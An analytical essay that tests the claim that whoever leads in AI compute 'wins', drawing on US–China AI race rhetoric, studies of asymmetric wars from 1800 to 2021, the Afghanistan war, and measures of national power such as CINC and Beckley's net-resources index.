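# Does material superiority decide technology races, or do legitimacy and alliances matter?

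## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Many governments and AI companies assume that whoever leads in computing power and talent will win the race for artificial intelligence, and that the winner will then get its way in trade, war and diplomacy. President Donald Trump put this view briefly on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Nine days later he told the United Nations General Assembly much the same about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) and said America was ahead of China "by a lot", as Innocent reported in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026).

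The phrase combines the claim that resources produce a technical lead with the claim that the lead then achieves its holder's goals. The White House web page for the *AI Action Plan*, the administration's 2025 strategy, does the same: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards", with economic and security benefits to follow. This presents influence over other countries as a result of size. That may be right, but it's an empirical claim that can be checked against two centuries of wars and technology races.

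The claim persuades officials largely because they fear finishing second. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that three ideas became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. The first was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was imminent. The second was that it would arrive suddenly, and the third was that whoever got there first would hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Anyone who accepts all three has little reason to wait, because a short delay could mean permanent subordination. The Biden administration set out to slow China by using chips as a *chokepoint*, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off.

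Politicians in both parties hold this belief. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's worry that an American pause could leave the country "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI, and Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer's warning that a country behind in AI would fall behind everywhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth concluded that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. Senator Ted Cruz also used the claim to argue against European-style regulation, and lobbyists used it to argue for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its political usefulness is a reason to check the claim more carefully, though it doesn't make the claim false.

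### What counts as winning

*Material superiority* is a lead in resources that could in principle be counted before anyone knows the result of a race. For a nineteenth-century army these were men, guns and money, and in AI they are chips, energy, money and skilled people. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) adds data and cloud capacity. Data still fits the definition, though it is hard to count because a small amount of one kind can be worth a great deal of another. The resource people quote most is *compute*, the computing power available for training and running AI models. QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a repost of an essay by Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs, puts US firms at roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms at around 10 percent.

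A *technology race* is a contest in which states or firms try to reach or hold a technical lead before their rivals. The definition deliberately omits a finish line. Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race had one, planting a flag on the Moon, whereas AI competition has no fixed endpoint and offers only small rewards for being briefly ahead. Späth disagrees in part. He argues that AI is a first-past-the-post race for the United States and China, and that compute and talent are key determinants of who wins. Everyone else, in his view, is in a different position because they can get AI that is good enough without building the best models themselves.

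*Strategic victory* means achieving the political, military or economic outcome that a technological lead was meant to bring, as distinct from holding the lead. People tend to mean one of three outcomes by "winning", and they often switch between them without noticing.

White House advisers have described winning most concretely as selling the technology or making it the world's standard. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser for AI, told an audience in September 2025 that the aim was for most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). David Sacks, Krishnan's boss, said it would count as winning if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, MeriTalk reported. This kind of victory is close to measurable. Krishnan suggested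 counting tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, though Axios noted that Chinese use would be hard to track. Some analysts expect market share to bring much more than revenue. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* places the great power that generates tokens most effectively at the "commanding heights" of a new international system.

Using the technology to achieve a military or political aim, such as deterring an attack, winning a war or making a rival drop a claim, is a different matter. Arbel and Tokson argue that to win a military AI race in any lasting sense, a state would have to conquer its competitor, wreck its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. That standard seems right for permanent dominance, but it's too strict for ordinary aims, since a state with a two-year lead might get what it wants in that time.

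Setting rules that others follow, such as safety requirements or limits on weapons, is different from winning market share, though the word "standard" makes the two easy to confuse. A plug becomes the standard when enough people buy it, whereas a safety rule needs governments willing to enforce it, sometimes against their own companies. A country can fill its data centres with American chips and still oppose American proposals at international meetings.

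A policy can help achieve one kind of victory and hinder another. At the same Axios event, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that selling American chips to China was self-defeating because the chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which slows them down. Both effects are real, and which matters more depends partly on which kind of victory is the goal.

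Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the contest further, into five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to shape the world's AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety that both sides should want to avoid. They warn that the United States could win at the frontier and still lose the broader contest. Kahl's later essay argues more generally that an edge in one area doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

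### Legitimacy, coercion and self-interest

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguishes three reasons why an actor might follow a rule it didn't make. It may fear punishment, which is coercion. It may judge that the rule serves its own interests. Or it may believe that the rule "ought to be obeyed", which is legitimacy. For example, a driver at an empty crossroads might stop at a red light because of the camera, because a lorry could come round the corner, or because they believe drivers should stop at red lights. An observer couldn't tell which reason applied just from seeing the driver stop.

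*Legitimacy* is the belief of others that an actor or rule ought to be accepted, apart from fear or gain. Thomas (2013) distinguishes legal, moral and social legitimacy. Hurd's idea is the social kind, which depends on what people believe, whether or not they are right, so those who follow a rule can see it as legitimate while an outsider sees it as unjust. Thomas also separates legitimacy from habit, which is a fourth reason to comply, alongside fear, gain and legitimacy. Habit could matter a lot in technology, where people keep using a system because they already know it.

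Coercion, self-interest and legitimacy can produce similar behavior while everything is going well, but Hurd expects them to produce different behavior under strain. An order that rests on coercion needs enormous spending on surveillance and enforcement, and compliance drops when the enforcer looks away. Coercion also breeds resentment, so each use makes willing compliance less likely next time. Under self-interest, members are loyal only as long as the benefits last, and they are ready to leave for something better. When people accept a rule as legitimate, they follow it routinely and give it special thought only when they consider breaking it. Legitimacy takes more effort to establish than coercion but less to maintain.

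Hurd acknowledges that legitimacy is hard to detect. He discusses five methods: counting how often states comply, listening to their reasons for complying, studying their excuses when they don't, watching whether other powerful actors help an institution under threat, and working out what the world would look like if each motive operated alone, then comparing that with the world as it is. He roughly follows the last method himself. None is conclusive. Actors may help a threatened institution out of fear or calculation rather than belief, and leaders' accounts of their own motives are not very reliable. Hurd replies to sceptics that coercion and self-interest are no easier to prove, so they should not be assumed by default. In practice, the three motives usually operate together.

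### Allies are partly a resource

An *alliance* is a formal commitment between states to support one another, usually in war. A *coalition* is a group of states acting together for a particular purpose, with or without a treaty. *Balancing* means arming or allying against a state that seems too strong or too threatening. *Hedging* means keeping ties with two rivals to avoid depending on either.

Kazakhstan openly hedges between the US and China. In 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later signed up as a founding member of the China-inspired World AI Cooperation Organization, according to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

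Kazakhstan's case also illustrates the main difficulty in this inquiry, which is that an alliance is partly a material resource. Kazakhstan brings critical minerals and cheap electricity to any group it joins, and allies in general bring factories, money and military bases. If the side with more allies wins, it may have won mainly because of the resources they supplied, with the relationship itself contributing very little.

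Causation can also run the other way, because strong states attract allies. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House proposes to turn the American lead in data centres, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance". If the plan succeeds, the United States will have both the best AI and the most partners, and nobody will be able to tell from the outcome alone which produced the victory. Timing helps a little, because support that existed before a lead can't be a result of it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that Washington already has a powerful network of allies, while Beijing still has to court third countries.

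An invented example of 100 contests shows how misleading a simple count can be. States with allies won 35 of their 50 contests, and states without allies won 20 of their 50, which seems to be strong evidence that allies matter. We can then sort the same contests by whether the state had more resources than its rival, including any its allies contributed.

| | More resources than the rival | Fewer resources than the rival |
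|---|---|---|
| With allies | 32 wins in 40 | 3 wins in 10 |
| Without allies | 8 wins in 10 | 12 wins in 40 |

The better-supplied side wins 80 percent of the time and the worse-supplied side 30 percent, whether or not it has allies, so the advantage of having allies has disappeared. Allies may still have mattered, though, since many of those 40 states may have had more resources only because their allies supplied them. Resources therefore need to be counted in two ways. Counting only each state's own resources helps to show whether having allies changes the result at all. Counting the allies' resources as well shows whether allies add anything beyond equipment such as trucks and ships, for example permission, information or staying power.

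The best evidence comes from comparing two states with similar resources but very different support, or similar support but very different resources. Comparing one state at two dates can also work if it lost its allies but kept its industrial capacity. Close matches are rare, and even a good one proves less than an experiment would, because states don't choose whom to support at random and may back whichever side already looks likely to win. Legitimacy is harder to demonstrate, and the most informative cases are those where support continued after the threats and payments behind it had stopped.

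### From inputs to outcome

Between a pile of chips and a strategic victory lie several steps, and a lead can get lost at any of them:

inputs → capability → adoption → leverage over others → outcome

Inputs are the countable resources, and capability is what the technology can do. The United States has a seven-to-one advantage in compute, but Kahl judged in January 2026 that the difference between the best American and Chinese models was already marginal for many practical jobs, such as summarising documents or writing routine code. This suggests that inputs alone don't settle capability. One reason is that know-how spreads to rivals. Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, the first of OpenAI's models to gain ability by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but rivals could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese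 firm DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that know-how doesn't spread this way in every field. Leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades because those fields depend on heavy capital and on skills nobody can learn from a paper.

Adoption happens when armies, firms and foreign customers put the capability to use. It is one part of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy, an army or the world after its invention. Kahl and Mitre thought the United States was weak at adoption because its procurement was slow, its security agencies lacked early access to the newest models, and its factories trailed China's in installing robots. Their assessment of the military may have quickly become outdated, since Späth reports that by February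 2026 American planners were using AI to select targets in Iran.

Leverage is the ability to change what others do by offering or withholding something. Wide adoption gives a supplier leverage only if users can't easily switch, and in AI they often can. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Späth finds that such models have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months. A supplier can't threaten to cut off a model the customer already has on its own machines. Even real leverage may fail if the target would rather go without than give in.

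Allies can matter at nearly every step, as suppliers of inputs, as customers, or as the additional governments whose help makes a cut-off effective. Legitimacy should matter most towards the end, when the leader needs others to comply and can't monitor them all.

The number of links matters in itself, because a lead can be lost at each one. If, for illustration, a lead had an 80 percent chance of carrying over at each of the four links, and the links were independent, it would reach the outcome about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). But the links may well not be independent. A large enough lead might carry over at all four together, which is roughly what believers in a decisive strategic advantage expect.

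## Wars between strong and weak states, 1800 to 2021

When American combat troops landed in Vietnam in 1965, the United States had about ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam. It left in 1973 without securing the independent, non-communist South Vietnam it had fought for. Political scientists call a war like this, in which one side has far greater material resources, an *asymmetric war*. There have been about 200 since 1800, depending on how large a gap in resources is required, which is enough to check how often the stronger side wins.

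Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explained the American failure in Vietnam by what each side stood to lose. North Vietnam couldn't invade America, so no defeat in Vietnam could threaten American survival. The war was total for the Vietnamese communists but limited for Washington, where it competed for money and attention with welfare programmes and the next election. At the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than a quarter of one percent of the American population. The United States had many more men to send, but each increase added to the burden at home and strengthened the opponents of the war.

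On this view, the weaker side can lose battles and still win the war if it survives and keeps inflicting losses until the stronger side is no longer willing to fight. The communists' Tet offensive of 1968 was a military failure by the usual measures, but afterwards Washington refused its generals more troops for the first time. The French army destroyed the rebel network in Algiers in 1957, partly through torture, but France still gave up Algeria in 1962. News of the torture increased opposition to the war in France, though Mack thinks the French turned against it mainly because of their own losses.

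He argued that moral objections also depend on the stakes. The bombing of Dresden caused no moral outrage in Britain, which was fighting for survival, while the bombing of Vietnamese civilians set off wide protest in America. If that's right, a war's legitimacy at home depends partly on how much the country has to lose. He expected dictatorships to resist such pressure better than democracies, but not to escape it. Portugal was his test case, since its authoritarian government was still fighting in Africa when he finished the article. A coup in Lisbon brought that government down in 1974, and by the end of 1975 Portugal had left its African colonies.

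Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, doubts that a state's size predicts how badly it wants to win. British leaders fought the Boers in 1899 partly because they thought the safety of India depended on controlling the Cape. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. Low stakes also can't explain why some small wars end quickly. Cianciara, in *How the Strong Lose Wars*, gives the example of Georgia in 2008. Its sovereignty was at risk, but it lost within days to Russia, whose survival was never in question. Mack's explanation applies only once a war has dragged on, so it doesn't explain why some wars drag on and others don't.

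### Two centuries of unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft measured a state's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's product, because big states have other commitments, and counted a war as asymmetric if the result was at least five times the weaker side's product. In the Vietnam War, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, which gives 485 trillion, or about 243 trillion after halving. North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops, which gives 4.9 trillion. The ratio is about 50:1, and Arreguín-Toft puts it at 53:1 after adding the allies that sent combat troops.

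Multiplying population by number of soldiers exaggerates the gap between two states. If a state has 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent, its product is about ten times as large and still passes the 5:1 test after halving. Some of the "strong" states in this record were therefore about three times the size of their opponents, a big but not overwhelming advantage.

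Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers 200 wars up to 2003, and the stronger side won 71.5 percent of them. That figure supports the view that material superiority usually decides wars, but the stronger side's share of wins fell in every half-century. Arreguín-Toft attributes the fall to wars in which the two sides used opposite kinds of strategy. The last column below, taken from the 2001 article, gives the share of such wars.

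| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The 48.8 percent is 21 wars out of 43, so judging a few outcomes differently would change the impression. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the stronger side. That makes sense for revolts, because rebels often succeed just by surviving. It makes less sense for the Korean War, which ended with the front line near the original border but is still counted as a defeat for the stronger side.

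### Direct and indirect strategies

Arreguín-Toft calls a strategy *direct* if it targets the enemy's ability to fight, by destroying its armed forces or blocking their advance, and *indirect* if it mainly targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, which avoids pitched battles and makes occupation expensive. The stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, for example by killing civilians or putting them in concentration camps.

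When both sides use the same approach, the stronger side can use its advantage directly. If two regular armies meet, the bigger one should win quickly. An army willing to destroy the villages that feed and hide guerrillas should also win, because guerrillas can't last without them. When the approaches differ, the war drags on. A regular army can't find guerrillas to fight, and bombing the cities of a country that defends itself conventionally tends to harden resistance. The delay gives the political pressures that Mack described time to take effect. In the 2001 data, wars in which the approaches differed lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 years for the rest.

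In a review for the French Ministry of Defence, the researcher Adrien Schu reproduces the main result of *How the Weak Win Wars*. The numbers of wars in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

| Strategies | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 76.8% (116) | 23.2% (35) |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 36.4% (8) | 63.6% (14) |

The difference between the rows is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second row rests on only 22 wars. If the stronger side had won three more of them, it would have won half. A 95 percent confidence interval for the 36.4 percent figure runs from about 20 to 57 percent.

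The first row is a bigger problem for the theory. Of the weaker side's 49 victories, 35 came in wars where both sides used the same approach, where its odds should have been worse under the theory. These include some of the most famous upsets. The appendix to the 2001 article lists Algeria, French Indochina, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach wars, although a footnote in the same article places Vietnam in the opposite group.

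The theory also explains little of the trend. If each kind of war had always had the win rates in the table and only the mix had changed, the rise in opposite-approach wars from 5.9 to 22.2 percent would have lowered the stronger side's success rate from about 74 to 68 percent. The rate actually fell from 88 to 49 percent. Something besides their opponents' choice of strategy was making strong states lose more often, since Schu found that their success rate dropped even in same-approach wars, from 93 percent in 1800–1849 to 68 percent in 1950–2003.

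The case study of Vietnam raises Mack's argument about stakes again. Arreguín-Toft thinks the United States had beaten the North militarily by 1969, partly through the Phoenix programme, which killed or captured Vietcong leaders. Schu replies that if so, the North's greater willingness to continue settled the war, not the clash of strategies. Arreguín-Toft answers that the victory came too late to save American public support, and that strategy caused the delay. These accounts are more compatible than Schu and Arreguín-Toft suggest, since strategy may determine how long a war lasts and the stakes may determine how long each side will tolerate it.

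Arreguín-Toft also argues that brutality may defeat guerrillas but always backfires when the aim is lasting political control, as it did in Algeria. A foreign army can't easily make up for a government that its own people don't trust. US Marines who lived in South Vietnamese villages fought the guerrillas well, but their success drew attention to the government's inability to protect its citizens. Another programme moved villagers into fortified hamlets, where corrupt officials stole much of the money and supplies meant for them, and many of the villagers began to support the Vietcong.

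### Why modern armies struggle against insurgents

In *Rage against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) examined whether the way states organise their armies could supply the missing explanation for the trend. They studied 286 insurgencies, which are long armed struggles by non-state groups against whoever governs, between 1800 and 2005. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who fought as guerrillas, so the sample is more uniform than Arreguín-Toft's, which mixes colonial conquests, revolts and wars between states. Great powers won nearly 81 percent of these insurgencies before the First World War and only 40 percent after it.

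Their explanation is that modern armies know too little about the people around them. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole their food locally, so they dealt with villagers every day and learned who held power and who helped the rebels. After 1917 armies increasingly relied on vehicles, which need fuel and spare parts from far away. More soldiers ran and maintained machines, and fewer went out on foot. An army that can't tell guerrillas from civilians ends up punishing both, which gives civilians a reason to join the guerrillas.

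To test this, Lyall and Wilson ranked armies after 1918 by the number of soldiers per vehicle. Going from the least to the most mechanised group cut the expected probability of winning by half, with a confidence interval of 7 to 89 percent. They also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne had about 68 soldiers per vehicle and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers per vehicle, and the larger task force it belonged to averaged 169 patrols, mostly in vehicles. The 101st learned more and did better. But the 4th had to control Saddam Hussein's home region, and much of the evidence came from 25 soldiers and marines, so Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive.

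Their results on power and outside help bear more directly on material superiority. Their measure of power is broader than Arreguín-Toft's and includes military spending, iron production and energy use. More powerful states did better against insurgents before 1918, but the link disappears in the main model for the later period. It returns in one of their models for the years after 1945, so the evidence that industrial power stopped mattering is mixed. Outside support for the rebels had a clearer effect. When insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country, the state's expected probability of winning after 1918 was 87 percent lower than when they had neither. (The interval runs from 52 to 119 percent, and a drop of more than 100 percent is impossible, so these estimates are rough.) Being a foreign occupier lowered the state's probability of winning by 59 percent.

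Some of this effect may reflect extra resources, or backers choosing sides that were already likely to win. But a refuge also depends on a neighbour's permission and on the stronger side's reluctance to cross the border. Arreguín-Toft found that outside support didn't explain his result, since weak sides without support were still three times as likely to win when the two sides used opposing strategies.

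Other researchers dispute the role of machines. Paul MacDonald, a political scientist, argues that colonial powers won in the nineteenth century because of their political advantages, including strong will at home, local collaborators and the freedom to choose which battles to fight. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in insurgencies from 1989 to 2016. This counts against the idea that mechanised armies hit civilians because they lack information, but the study didn't examine who won. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* concludes from studies of American and British units in Iraq that mechanisation can't be judged separately from how commanders use their forces. The decline in victories by the stronger side is well documented, but its cause is not settled.

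### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The gap in resources was even wider in Afghanistan than in Vietnam. In 2001 the United States had roughly 285 million people and 1.4 million active troops, and the Taliban had perhaps 50,000 fighters. Even if we count the whole Afghan population of about 20 million as the Taliban's, Arreguín-Toft's formula gives a ratio of about 200:1. By 2020 the American economy was about a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's.

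The United States first aimed to overthrow the Taliban government for sheltering al-Qaeda, and did so in about two months. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book could therefore present Afghanistan as a war the United States had won in a few months. Anyone classifying the war after 2021 would record a defeat. The aim had changed in the meantime, as Washington and its allies tried to build a new Afghan state with elections and a national army.

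Cianciara argues that this kind of aim explains most defeats of strong states. They tend to lose when they try to transform the weaker side's political or social system, and to win when they only want to change its behavior. NATO, for example, forced Yugoslav troops out of Kosovo in 1999 without first replacing the government in Belgrade. His evidence is thin, since only seven wars from 1990 to 2008 met his definition, and it is unsurprising that ambitious aims fail more often. But the distinction fits Afghanistan, where the same superiority was enough for the first aim but not the second.

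The United States spent heavily on the war in Afghanistan for twenty years but never treated it as a war for survival. By August 2021, the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction had counted $837 billion spent on fighting and $145 billion on rebuilding. The dead included 2,443 American troops and at least 66,000 Afghan troops. Yet the American force peaked at around 100,000, or about 0.03 percent of the US population, a far smaller share than in Vietnam.

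The Taliban turned to guerrilla war after learning early that they would lose large open battles. Their leaders sheltered in Pakistan, whose officials denied helping them. American forces struck targets across the border but never tried to occupy the refuge. Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and many American supplies travelled on its roads. Lyall and Wilson associate defeat with foreign occupation and with rebels who have help and shelter abroad, and both conditions were present in Afghanistan.

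The stronger side in Afghanistan also had allies. NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause for the first time after the attacks of September 11, the UN Security Council authorised an international force, and dozens of countries sent troops. Few American wars have had wider international approval, which counts against the view that allies and legitimacy bring victory. The government in Kabul had much less approval at home. Accusations of fraud overshadowed the presidential elections of 2009, 2014 and 2019, and two rivals held inaugurations on the same day after the 2019 election. Foreign donors paid for about three-quarters of public spending.

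In February 2020 the United States signed a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban, leaving out the Afghan government. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, two weeks before the last American troops left. On paper the government had around 300,000 soldiers and police, far more than the Taliban.

Fear and self-interest could have caused the Afghan government's collapse in 2021 even if it had some legitimacy. American air support was ending and the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft were leaving. Many soldiers had gone without pay or supplies, and a commander who expected the Taliban to win had good reason to make a deal early. The earlier Soviet-backed government in Kabul was also unpopular, but it lasted three years after the Soviet withdrawal of 1989 and fell only after Moscow's aid had stopped. Most likely, weak legitimacy left the Afghan state dependent on American support,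 and it fell when that support ended.

Material superiority let the United States keep the Taliban out of power for two decades, and al-Qaeda launched no second attack from Afghanistan on the scale of September 11. But the United States could not create an Afghan government that would survive without it.

### What the record of wars leaves out

All these studies count only wars, so they leave out weak states that give in without fighting. Suppose strong and weak states have 100 disputes. The weak state yields in 70. The other 30 lead to war, and the strong state wins 15. These studies would show strong states winning half the time, even though they got their way in 85 of the 100 disputes.

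Arreguín-Toft's list of wars counts the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian revolt of 1956 as a victory for the strong. It omits the suppression of the Czechoslovak reform movement in 1968, where Moscow met little armed resistance and got what it wanted with less effort. French rule in Indochina is an even larger omission. Mack notes that France held the region for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000 men. A list of wars records the conquest, the revolts and the final defeat, but not the decades of obedience in between. Arreguín-Toft accepts that power can deter rivals or frighten them into concessions, so his win rate shouldn't be read as a measure of what power achieves.

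Selection also works in the other direction, because strong states avoid wars they expect to lose. MacDonald's point about colonial powers choosing their battles suggests this may explain part of the trend. If nineteenth-century empires mostly fought opponents they could beat, and later governments had to defend whatever they already held, win rates would fall even if material superiority helped as much as before. Nobody can measure these effects exactly without a list of the wars that never happened. The hidden concessions probably have the larger effect, so the 71.5 percent is more likely to understate than overstate how often the strong get their way.

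Most of the famous upsets were also limited wars for the side that lost. The United States committed only a small part of its strength to Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it remained a superpower after both. Mack contrasts such wars with the two world wars, in which both sides were fighting for survival and neither faced the same limits on mobilisation. His explanation therefore applies poorly to a contest between great powers that both believe their survival is at stake, but better when a leading power tries to impose terms on a smaller country that cares more about the result.

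Another problem is that the measure of power leaves out wealth and technology. Arreguín-Toft considered using national income but lacked figures from before the 1920s, and he treated technology as something that multiplies power rather than as part of it. As a result, his list records the Second Opium War of 1856–1860 as a defeat for the stronger side. Britain and France won that war, so the "strong" state must have been China, with its huge population and army. The list also records Japan's victory over China in 1895 and Israel's over its Arab neighbours in 1967 as defeats for the stronger side. Reclassifying these three wars would raise the stronger side's success rate in same-approach wars only from 76.8 to about 79 percent. But in all three, the side with better weapons and organisation beat the side with more people, so counting them as victories of the weak hides the winners' own material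 advantage.

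## How well measures of national power predict who wins

In a 2018 article, *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley criticized the way most researchers add up a country's resources. He argued that a measure that took account of wealth would turn upsets like the Opium Wars into expected victories. Material superiority would then look more decisive than the record of asymmetric wars suggests.

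### The standard index

The usual measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a state's shares of the world total for six resources. A state that had the entire world total of all six would score 1. *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores for every state from 1816 to 2022. It comes from the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on wars. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to *cow_nmc*, a manual page for the conflict-data software peacesciencer.

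Take two invented countries. Bigland is populous and poor, and Richland is small and rich.

| Share of world total | Bigland | Richland |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 3% |
| Urban population | 12% | 4% |
| Military personnel | 15% | 3% |
| Military spending | 6% | 8% |
| Iron and steel production | 9% | 8% |
| Energy consumption | 10% | 10% |
| **Average (CINC)** | **12%, or 0.12** | **6%, or 0.06** |

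Researchers often compare two sides using a *capability ratio*, which is one side's score divided by the sum of both. Bigland's ratio is 0.12 ÷ 0.18, or 0.67, which would suggest that Bigland wins, but about two-thirds of Bigland's score comes from the three rows for numbers of people.

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the codebook for the index, warns that equal amounts of a resource may not add equally to capability. The index leaves out political institutions and the government's legitimacy, on the grounds that these affect how efficiently a state uses its resources but are not resources themselves. It was designed to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, not to be the best predictor of success in war.

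Because the score is an average, a single wrong number can also change it a lot. An earlier release listed 15.2 million Russian soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million, and correcting that typo cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

Even with correct data, CINC can produce strange results. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) points out that it greatly exaggerates Soviet strength before 1990, because the Soviet Union spent so much on its armed forces. The index also has China overtaking the United States in 1995, which few people would accept. That complaint is reasonable, but *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) notes that researchers tend to judge such indexes by a subjective "smell test". A ranking that matches what experts already believe may still predict winners poorly.

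### Beckley's alternative

Beckley argues that CINC and GDP are *gross* measures, which count a country's resources without subtracting what it uses to keep going. A country has to feed its people and keep order, and inefficient factories use a lot of material to make a little. A poor country with a huge population may have almost nothing left for a contest with a rival. In his view, *net* resources, those that remain after these uses, are what matter.

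Nobody has good figures for such costs over two centuries, so Beckley uses a shortcut. He multiplies GDP by GDP per person, treating the first as a measure of size and the second as a measure of efficiency. The formula can also be written another way:

GDP × GDP per person = population × (GDP per person)²

Income per person therefore counts twice. A country with double its rival's income per person needs only a quarter of the rival's population to match it.

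Suppose Bigland has 200 million people with an average income of $2,000, and Richland has 30 million with an average of $10,000. Bigland has the larger economy, but Richland is well ahead on Beckley's measure. The table also includes *surplus domestic product*, which the political scientists Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. It subtracts the cost of subsistence directly, at $3 a day per person.

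| Measure | Bigland | Richland | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 0.12 | 0.06 | Bigland, 2 to 1 |
| GDP | $400 billion | $300 billion | Bigland, 1.3 to 1 |
| Surplus domestic product | $181 billion | $267 billion | Richland, 1.5 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per person (trillions) | 800 | 3,000 | Richland, 3.75 to 1 |

The last two rows put the same country ahead, but by different margins. Beckley's argument about costs doesn't imply that income should count exactly twice, so his ranking is more trustworthy than his ratios. Squaring GDP also magnifies any errors in it. Kitchen recalls that a routine revision of Nigeria's statistics in 2014 raised its GDP by 89 percent. On Beckley's measure, this would have made Nigeria about 3.6 times as powerful (1.89²) without any change in its actual economy or military.

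Fisunoglu and colleagues also doubt that poverty is such a handicap. North Vietnam was much poorer than South Vietnam, yet it mobilised its people very effectively. They prefer to adjust GDP for life expectancy and for how much tax a government raises relative to the most a country of its type could raise. This measure fits Vietnam better, but they judge the rival measures by how plausible the trends since 1980 look, not by how many winners each predicts.

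### The Opium Wars and other rivalries

In 1839 Britain went to war with China after Chinese officials seized and destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. China had the world's largest economy and roughly 800,000 soldiers on paper. The British force numbered about 20,000 at its largest. China still lost, and in 1842 it gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. A second war ended in 1860 with British and French troops in Beijing.

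Beckley argues that China lost because very little of its wealth was available for fighting Britain. Most of it went on feeding around 400 million people, and the army was scattered across the empire to keep order. During the second war the government was also fighting the Taiping rebellion, a civil war that killed perhaps 20 million people. Britain had a far smaller economy but could spare steamships and modern guns to send to the other side of the world.

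The explanation is convincing, though the shortcut fits the first war less well than the second. Older estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison put China's GDP at about six times Britain's in 1820 and four times in 1850. Multiplying each country's GDP by its GDP per person gives the following figures, in trillions.

| Year | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 137 | 62 |
| 1850 | 148 | 147 |
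| 1870 | 101 | 320 |

By these numbers, China would still have been somewhat ahead of Britain in 1839. The estimates are rough, so the date when Britain overtook China could easily be wrong by a decade or two. But Britain's victory in the first war probably depended on particular weapons and ships in ways that a measure of the whole economy can't show.

Beckley tested his measure on long rivalries between great powers in which gross and net resources gave different results. Besides Britain and China, he looked at Japan and China from 1874 to 1945, Germany and Russia from 1891 to 1917, and the United States and the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1991. The side with more net resources came out ahead in all four, although gross measures rated the loser as equal or stronger. The Soviet case is evidence only against CINC, since the American economy was always larger.

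His measure predicted the winner in all four cases, but he chose them because the measures disagreed. He also compared the measures across a much larger set of wars and disputes, and his again predicted more winners than GDP or CINC. Any improvement there is bound to be smaller, because in most disputes the same state leads on every measure. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, the measures might agree on 80, with the leader winning 60 of those. If net resources predicted the winner in 14 of the other 20 and gross resources in 6, the totals would be 74 and 66. These look similar, even though the net measure was right more than twice as often when the two disagreed.

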